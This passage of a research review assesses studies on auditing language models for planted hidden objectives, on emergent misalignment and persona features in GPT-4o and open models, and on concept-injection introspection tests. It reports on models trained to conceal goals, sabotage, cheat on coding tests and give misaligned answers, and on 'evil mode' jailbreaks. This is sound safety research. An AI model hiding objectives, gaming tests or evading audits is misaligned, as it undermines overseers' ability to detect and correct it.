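Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the team had trained the target. On models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on transcripts, the rate stayed at about 34 percent with or without them, and with the stronger concealment training they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs helped little on any kind of model. Honesty steering hurt because the steered models often confessed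 to things they hadn't done, and the agent followed the false leads.

The SAE did help with some models. On one that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without help and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of governments suggested what to ask about. Two of the black-box tools did better, at 15 of 16. Another model was trained to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The team calls this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can surface the right evidence without the agent using it. A better agent or an experienced human might get more out of the same features, so the low SAE scores partly reflect the agent's limitations.

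Shenoy and colleagues used the same 56 models to test their add-on and reported 59 percent, against 53 percent for the next-best tool. But AuditBench reports 58.0 percent for its own best tool, so the add-on's lead may be six points or only one.

AuditBench's agents also can't search the training data, which was the deciding advantage in Anthropic's game, so their position is closer to that of the losing team. Like the analysis of the Llama copy, AuditBench uses Goodfire's SAE for the unmodified model, which wasn't trained on the documents describing the planted behaviour. Its results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about auditing a model with public tools, but much less about an audit by the developer, which has the training data and can train an SAE on it.

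### Whether the planted flaw is a fair test

Work from outside Anthropic gives more reason to be careful about what model organisms can prove. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a group at Carnegie Mellon University fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

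The group wanted to know whether the tool contributed anything that the agent couldn't learn by asking the model. It proved that a tool can improve the best possible accuracy by at most

gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the ten known decisions and V is the model's own explanation. I measures how much information W adds about Y once the agent knows X, D and V. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain can't exceed ten percentage points.

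The experiments supported this. When the group had trained the models to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Gemma Scope's SAEs and circuit-tracer, the tools that most outside checks rely on, gave no reliable benefit. Similarly, the SAE's apparent success in Anthropic's game is weaker evidence of its value because semantic search could do the same job without looking inside the model.

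How a flaw gets into a model also affects how easily a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms from 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models, covering three harmless quirks, including a fixation on submarines. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the quirk showed up about equally often whatever the method. The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed between quirks and sometimes between base models.

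The most realistic method worked the quirk into OLMo's original post-training data, which is public. For two of the four tools, activation steering and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), quirks trained this way were essentially always the hardest or second-hardest to detect. The oracles identified 41.1 percent of the quirks in models trained directly, but 16.3 percent in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results. These are very small models with trivial quirks, so the exact figures won't carry over to a 70B model with an objective. But the open copy differs from the original in training method and base model, both of which affected the results here.

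Fine-tuning can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that a sample of the released Pando models kept 85.7 percent of Gemma's score on a test of chat quality. After they retrained the same rules with DPO, the models recovered much of their lost ability, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. They therefore recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, which supports the choice Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made for the copy. They also list Anthropic's original game and AuditBench as studies that measured only how often a model shows the planted behaviour. This seems a little harsh on AuditBench, whose appendix reports checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following.

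### What the copy tests

The open copy tests whether the training method works on another model. With both Haiku and Llama, training on documents about reward-model biases and then on exploiting most of those biases produced a model that also exploits the rest. Nobody has repeated the experiment that tested whether people can find such an objective by examining the model, though the copy could be used for new audits.

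Anthropic has continued to test audits in-house. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced agents that found hidden goals in tests and that the company said it was using to audit frontier models like Claude 4. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reported that a human working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two benign ones. That task was easier than the 2025 game in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

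The verdict on the claim that blind auditors can uncover a hidden objective is "untested". The project that rebuilt the model doesn't count as an outside check because some of the original authors took part, and it didn't include an audit. Outside results on SAEs are discouraging, but they come from tests of other flaws in smaller models, using dictionaries that weren't trained on the documents in question.

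The missing experiment would now be awkward to run on the copy itself, because the write-up reveals the answer. Human auditors who have read it can't be blind, and neither can an AI agent whose training data included it. An outside group could instead invent new biases, train a model on them with the released method, and train an SAE partly on the new documents. It would then need several teams with the SAE and several without, because with only one of each, a single talented auditor could decide the result. All the teams would need semantic search and the training data.

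## Misaligned persona features in GPT-4o and in open models

Researchers gave the auditing-game models their flaws on purpose, but a model can also become broadly flawed when its training data contain only a narrow flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions that didn't mention the security holes. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance arguing that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

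The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as Betley, Warncke and colleagues' *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent for the original. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The broad misalignment didn't appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as teaching security.

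### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

In June 2025 OpenAI proposed an explanation for emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues). The team generated questions with right and wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

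To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used model diffing, which compares activations before and after further training. It trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It then ran GPT-4o and the misaligned copies on 44 open-ended prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, and computed for each feature i

Δ_i = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

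The team steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. For the 40 most promising, it chose the highest steering strength that made no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent. This limit matters because steering any model strongly enough makes its answers incoherent, and a judge might count some of those answers as harmful.

Ten features stood out, and feature #10, so called because its activation rose the tenth most, had the strongest effect. Steering GPT-4o toward it caused misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned copies away from it reduced them. OpenAI's announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), says that steering away from the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

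The change in the feature's activation also separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones. When 5 percent of the training answers were bad, the feature was already much more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad answers for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was also more active in a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That copy scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

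Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. When the team steered the original GPT-4o toward it, prediction error fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the right-advice ones. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce error by making the feature more active, which affects answers on every subject.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They knew the misbehaviour in advance, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. To show that the prompts weren't essential, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data. Feature #10 ranked 58th, and three features related to sarcasm also made the top 100. They didn't test whether an auditor who knew nothing about the misbehaviour would have picked out these features.

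OpenAI released its evaluation prompts, its grading instructions and the code that generates the datasets, so outsiders can make any open model misaligned in the same way and score it with the same questions. They can't check feature #10 itself, because GPT-4o's activations aren't public.

### Convergent discoveries

Two other studies came out at about the same time. As Wang and colleagues summarise them, Turner and colleagues made emergent misalignment appear in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and models of 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying 99 percent coherent. A tiny LoRA adapter was enough. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest kind, changes a weight matrix W to

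W′ = W + b aᵀ

For any input x, the matrix's output then changes by (a · x) b. The size of this change depends on x, but the change always lies along b. Turner and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with only one such adapter on one matrix, so changing a single matrix's output along one line can be enough.

Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction in the activations of a similar Qwen2.5 model by subtracting the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean on misaligned answers, without using a feature dictionary. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

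These papers are convergent evidence, not replications, because their teams weren't testing a claim that OpenAI had already published. Convergence has an advantage over replication here. Soligo and colleagues weren't looking for a match to feature #10 and didn't use an SAE, so neither loose matching nor a quirk of dictionaries can explain why both teams found a direction that can be used to increase or reduce misalignment. But they didn't test OpenAI's other claims, such as the early warning. The studies also built on Betley and colleagues' evaluation, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

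A third project began independently of OpenAI's and partly replicated its results. Arditi (2025), in *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, released dictionaries for the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Arditi did the work with Chen in Anthropic's fellowship programme in May 2025, and they stopped pursuing it when they learned of OpenAI's work. After fine-tuning both models on bad medical advice, they looked for features whose directions were closest to the average change in activations. One Llama feature was active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play an evil character, much like the one OpenAI found. Removing ten selected features from one layer of each model greatly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

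They also found that the suspicious features became more active after training on good medical advice, although less than after bad advice. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever such a feature became more active could therefore flag harmless fine-tuning. OpenAI's detector perfectly separated misaligned from aligned copies of its own model, but a threshold that works for GPT-4o may not work for another model.

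### OpenAI's method on four open models

The closest replication is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026). The group, at the University of Bonn, applied OpenAI's diffing method to the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using Arditi's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen and Google's Gemma Scope releases for the Gemma models. For each feature, the group compared a copy of the model trained on subtly harmful advice with a copy trained on good advice on the same subject. This cancels changes that any training on that subject would cause.

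The group looked at the features that had shifted most and picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as jailbreaks or manipulation. It then steered the aligned copies with these features and, as a control, with 50 random features from the same pool.

| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful advice, across three subjects | Highest rate after good advice | Average rate when steering with selected features | Average rate when steering with random features |
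|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1% | 0.4% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7% | 0.4% | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 0.4% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0% | 0% | – | – |

The averages for selected features are low because only a fifth of them caused any misalignment, but some had large effects. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature active on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for fine-tuning. Random features selected in the same way rarely had such an effect.

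The results were less clear-cut than OpenAI's in three ways. Steering worked best on the Gemma models, and far fewer features worked on Llama and Qwen. The rise in a feature's activation didn't predict how well it steered. Features that strongly caused misalignment also didn't always reverse it. Steering copies of Gemma 2 away from a feature for megalomaniac declarations cut misalignment to about 1 percent, but steering away from the strongest inducing features in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to realign the models across subjects.

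Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues identified had also appeared in Arditi and Chen's work. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and selection methods, so the overlap suggests that neither choice determined the result. But both teams used the same Llama dictionary, and one trained with another random seed might have yielded different features.

### OpenAI's own open-weight model

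Outsiders can test OpenAI's claim on one of its own released models, gpt-oss 20B. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) includes it alongside three sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. gpt-oss gave no misaligned answers to the paper's questions before fine-tuning, 11 after training on secure code, and 81 after training on insecure code. Gemma 2 27B gave 6 after training on the same insecure code, so a model may be little affected by one dataset and still become misaligned after training on another.

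They explain the effect by the geometry of features. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. If fine-tuning pushes activations by an amount α along an insecure-code direction, any other feature j changes by about

Δf_j ≈ α (d_j · d_insecure)

where d_j and d_insecure are the two directions. In gpt-oss, insecure-code features had an average cosine similarity of 0.168 to toxic features, compared with 0.076 for secure-code features. A push of 10 along an average insecure-code direction would thus raise a toxic feature by about 1.7, and the same push along a secure-code direction would raise it by about 0.8. When Minegishi and colleagues removed the half of a mixed dataset that lay closest to toxic features, misalignment fell by 34.5 percent, more than when they removed random examples.

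The gpt-oss measurement shows that the behaviour appears and that some directions lie close together, but showing that one feature controls the behaviour would require steering. The materials for that test are public, including OpenAI's training data and Arditi's dictionary for gpt-oss.

### More than one direction

OpenAI's later work also suggests that a single direction doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. In December 2025, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's answer. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in all the misaligned copies, with less than 1 percent incoherence. But suppressing many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little harm to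 the original model. OpenAI concluded that misaligned features drive the bad behaviour and assistant features protect against it.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reached a similar result with a different kind of dictionary, trained on the original and fine-tuned models together. It found two important features, one that controls misalignment and one that controls refusal. Steering with the misalignment feature was better at causing bad behaviour than at removing it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found a direction in Qwen2.5 models that causes misalignment, but they say the effect depends on the training method.

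*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports the most sceptical results. It reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. OpenAI had reported that about 120 samples of secure code cut misalignment to 0.1 percent, and that result needs the same check for answer length. *An Emergent Mirage* also describes the evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment as limited.

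### Whether the direction is a persona

Experiments can show that a direction changes a model's behaviour, but calling that direction a persona is an interpretation. OpenAI uses "persona feature" to mean a feature that represents a character with consistent traits, rather than a single trait such as hostility. In OpenAI's account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and training it on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give such advice.

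OpenAI had several reasons for the label. On web text, feature #10 was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi fighter pilot. On chat data, it was active on jailbreaks, and its peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that give the model a transgressive character from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering with it made GPT-4o sound like a comic villain. In a related experiment that didn't involve the feature, the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes wrote of adopting a "bad boy persona" after training that rewarded bad answers.

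Most of this evidence also fits a simpler label, such as hostile or transgressive speech, which is common in both villains' quotes and persona jailbreaks. To tell the two labels apart, researchers could measure the feature on prompts that assign a harmless character, such as a cheerful pirate, and on hostile text with no identifiable speaker. The kind of persona feature OpenAI describes should also account for the character's other traits. Feature #10 made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a separate sarcasm feature did.

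The open-model results support parts of both readings. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their steering features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt, including demands for worship and rigid views about gender, which looks more like several characters or themes than one toxic persona.

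Minegishi and colleagues explain the effect by overlap between feature directions, without needing characters. Their toxic features mostly promote swear words and insults. Betley and colleagues' control is a problem for a simple version of this account, because insecure code with a stated teaching purpose contains the same security holes but doesn't cause the effect. For the account to hold, the stated purpose would have to change which features the training strengthens.

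*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the strongest case for the persona interpretation. It extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so they can't merely describe the damage. It also includes random controls and a test that separates persona from style. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes preserving this ability during harmful training to test whether the assistant still shifts toward a harmful character.

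*Where is the Mind?* (2026) says the first investigations "confirmed that persona vectors are the mechanistic basis" of the effect, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) calls the reason narrow data generalises so broadly "contested".

### Verdicts

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad training causes broad misalignment | Qualified | It appeared in all the open model families tested, but its strength varied greatly and it was sensitive to details of the data |
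| Individual features control the effect (the headline) | Qualified | Steering worked on four open models and beat random features, but several features did the job and some only in one direction |
| A feature's rise gives early warning | Untested | Minegishi and colleagues followed open models during training, but similarity to harmful features and misaligned answers rose together, and none of the open-model studies repeated the experiment with small shares of bad data |
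| The feature represents a persona | Not settled by these tests | The descriptions fit, but the same results have other explanations |

The overall verdict is "qualified". There is strong outside evidence that some directions control misalignment, since teams found them with and without dictionaries. The name "persona" depends mainly on how researchers interpret the texts that activate the features.

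## Whether models can notice a concept injected into them

Researchers had to work out what OpenAI's persona feature meant from the texts that activated it. If a model could report what was active inside it, they could ask it directly, and auditors could ask it about hidden objectives. Chatbots readily describe inner states, but they learned from text in which people do the same, so an answer that sounds introspective is weak evidence of introspection. In October 2025 Anthropic published an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who was also first author on the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. It avoids this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and testing whether the model notices it.

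### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, called the technique concept injection. It is a form of steering. He gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation a at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then computed a vector for each word c:

v_c = a(c) − average of a(w) over 100 other words w

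The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. He did this for 50 words.

Next he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. The prompt ended with the question "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" In injection trials he multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. In control trials he added nothing.

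Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept, but not before reporting the thought. "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread" would pass, but a reply that began with "Bread" would fail even if it went on to report an injection. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it notices the injection, and a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

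Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. With 50 trials per setting, that is about ten successes, and chance alone could move the figure by some ten points either way. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also tends to raise the success rate. The production models never reported an injection in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent.

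Lindsey concluded that current models have "some functional awareness of their own internal states", which he called highly unreliable and dependent on context. He set four criteria for such awareness:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- The influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state before it reports it.

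He said he had only indirect evidence for the last one. He suggested that a simple mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the result. He was not surprised that the model named the concept, because a steered model tends to produce text about the concept once it has answered yes.

Lindsey also ran controls. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often. Random vectors worked only when they were much larger, and then in 9 of 100 trials. Another prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. The detection rate with that prompt was 18 percent. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, 2 of 50 replies suggested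 introspection.

Further experiments tested whether models can distinguish injected concepts from text they are reading, whether they can disown words that someone else put in their reply, and whether they can "think about" a word on request. Most of the work on open models concerns the first experiment.

### Whether "yes" is about the injection

Lindsey's control for a bias toward yes counted answers, which can hide a large change inside the model. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let L be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If these are the only two options,

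P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

As a hypothetical example, suppose that injecting any vector halves L, the log-odds of a yes, whatever the question. If the question about injected thoughts starts at L = −4, it moves to −2, and the chance of a yes rises from 1.8 to 12 percent. A factual question that starts at −12 moves to −6, where the chance of a yes is only 0.25 percent. A researcher counting answers would find detections and no general bias toward yes, although the vector halved L for both questions.

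In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They compared its logits with those from a run without injection and counted any move toward yes as a detection. By this measure the model was 97.3 percent accurate when they injected strongly at the first layer. But the same injections moved its answers to factual questions about as far, by 3.22 logits compared with 3.19 for the detection question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

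Their 97.3 percent also isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent. Without an injection, L was −3.96, so a shift of 3.19 would still leave the model favouring no. The experiment shows that a logit shift on this question is no evidence of introspection in Llama 3.1 8B. It is weaker evidence about a model that actually answers yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds the same confound in Llama 3.1 8B but notes that it may not arise in a model as large as Claude Opus 4.

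Hahami and colleagues then designed tasks that a model can't solve just by being pushed toward answering yes. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it was right up to 83 percent of the time. On both tasks, Llama did better than chance only when the injection was in an early layer, whereas Claude did best with injections two thirds of the way through its layers. A model could also solve the sentence task without any knowledge of its own state. If the altered sentence drew more attention, a question asking for a sentence number could lead the model to give that sentence's number.

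An independent researcher extended the logit comparison to 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. The score for each model was

score = (shift in L on the detection question) − (shift in L on factual questions)

The average was 0.013 logits (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), so there was no overall sign that injection affects the detection question in particular. But individual models ranged from +4.14 for a 1.7B Qwen model to −2.83 for a 32B one.

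The model's confidence before injection best predicted the shift. Answers that had been a confident no moved toward yes, and answers that had been a confident yes, such as when asked whether the Earth is round, moved toward no. Injection seems to make these models less certain of their answers, which resembles the invented case above. The researcher also asked about a specific concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. The matching concept did not shift answers toward yes significantly more than the different one in any of the 14 models.

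### Detection without the right concept

The largest open models do sometimes report an injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts, including his original 50, and graded detection and identification separately. At each model's best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. The highest rates of correctly identifying the concept were 13.9 percent for Qwen and 12.9 percent for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

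When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it.

Three further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the concept:

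- In the original conversation the model replies "Ok." before the question. Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the injected word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. Correct identification rose more than detection at every layer, and there were still no false positives.
- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in the later layers.
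- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Researchers infer that the models detect something unusual, often guess that the concept is "apple", and name the right concept only when continued steering pushes it into their reply. This explains how a model could meet the naming requirement in Lindsey's criterion without any access to the concept.

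Lederman and Mahowald's controls are the most demanding of these studies, because they kept the wording of the experiment and changed only what it asked about. At many layers, the models answered yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at a layer and strength where these two rates differed clearly, Qwen answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often than either when asked about injected thoughts in itself. Lederman and Mahowald treat the difference between the rates for the model itself and for another model as the real effect, but they picked these layers partly because the rate for another model was low there, which makes the difference look larger.

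### Two results on Llama 3.1 405B

Another independent researcher tested Llama 3.1 405B using Lindsey's full criterion and found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 controls. Weak injections produced coherent replies that didn't mention the concept, and strong ones made the model name the concept in nonsensical text. The researcher tentatively concluded that Claude's ability comes from Anthropic's post-training.

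The two results can both be right, mainly because the studies tested different layers of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30. The 400 trials were all at layer 84, about two thirds of the way through, which is the relative depth where Claude had done best. Smaller sweeps at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. Lederman and Mahowald found very little at similar depths. The model detected an injection 4.3 percent of the time at layer 70 and correctly identified the concept 0.7 percent of the time at layer 80. If the true rate were 0.7 percent, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6 percent of the time. The actual probability is higher, because Lederman and Mahowald left garbled replies out of their rates, so the success rate over all trials would be lower.

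The studies differ in other ways too:

| | Lederman and Mahowald | The strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 | 2 (love and text in capitals) |
| Layers | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 | 84, with smaller sweeps at 70, 90 and 100 |
| Success | Detection and identification graded separately, with a lenient grader | Detection followed by correct naming, in a coherent reply |
| Replies counted | Only those coherent enough to judge | All of them |
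| Best result | 31.7% detected, 12.9% identified | 0% |

The strengths aren't comparable either, because the same multiplier has a different effect when the vector is longer. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41. The strict test also ran the model with its weights rounded to eight bits, which the researcher listed as a possible cause of the failure.

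Mechanisms can be at different depths in different models, as Trott found for simple attention heads, so the relative depth copied from Claude may not be right for Llama, though it was a reasonable first guess. A strict test at layer 30 with several hundred concepts would show whether Llama ever fully meets Lindsey's criterion. Until then, the choice of layer is the simplest explanation of the null result, which is only weak evidence that Anthropic's training is special.

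### Removing the injection before the question

A concept injected while a model is answering can affect the answer directly. To avoid this, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then switched the steering off and asked the model about the injection. The model could still use what it had stored about the earlier tokens, so any trace of the injection had to come from that stored information.

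With a plain description of the experiment, the probability that the model answered yes was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also included the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could in principle read its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. Filler text of the same length helped much less with this wording.

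The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, so its effect isn't general. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best, at 84 percent, when it was asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and filler text came before the question. It did about as well when it was wrongly told that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

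To test whether the trace identified the concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how many bits of information the answer gives about the injected concept. The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. They recovered 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 with the document. With the best of 24 prompts, they recovered 1.66 bits by reading the answer at layer 62 of 64. In that setting, the model picked programming 99.9 percent of the time when it was the injected concept and death 89 percent of the time when it was, but it never picked cats or bread.

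Lederman and Mahowald point out that this shows the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, so it need not conflict with their finding that detection does not depend on content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also report that mutual information was highest where detection was at chance, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability to notice a concept and identify it.

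They also tested for a general bias toward answering yes. On questions with clear answers, the probability of a yes moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but changes in probability have the weakness described earlier for answers near 0 or 100 percent. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it moved more than on the question about injection. The largest shift on the injection question was bigger, at 39.1 points. Uncertainty therefore probably contributes to the result but doesn't fully explain it.

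The logit lens showed that the probability of a "yes" answer approached 100 percent around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in both of their models, so something in the late layers of these models suppresses the "yes."

### What the circuit in Gemma 3 27B does

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Gemma Scope 2's transcoders to look for what makes Gemma 3 27B say yes when asked whether it notices an injected concept. Two of the six researchers, including Lindsey, work at Anthropic, so this isn't an outside check.

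Researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected about 39 percent of them and had no false positives with the original prompt. Some features, which the team calls gates, push the model to answer no when nothing unusual is happening. A much larger set, the evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and different concepts activate different carriers. The carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

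To test this, the team kept the injection in place but set the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When the team instead gave the gates the values they have during an injection, in a run without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of cases. The 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had no such effect.

Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later layers, which fits the evidence from the two larger models. Detection still depended partly on the concept. The model noticed the concept of trees 97 percent of the time but never noticed monuments, and a simple regression on the concept vectors explained 44 percent of the variation. Different concepts probably disturb the model to different degrees.

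Whether a model can detect an injected concept depends heavily on its post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without appeared only after direct preference optimisation. But post-training also suppresses detection. Removing the direction that controls refusals from the chat-tuned Gemma raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower strength, and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training a single vector into the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts it had not seen in training, with no false positives. A low detection rate in an ordinary chat model may therefore understate its ability to detect injections.

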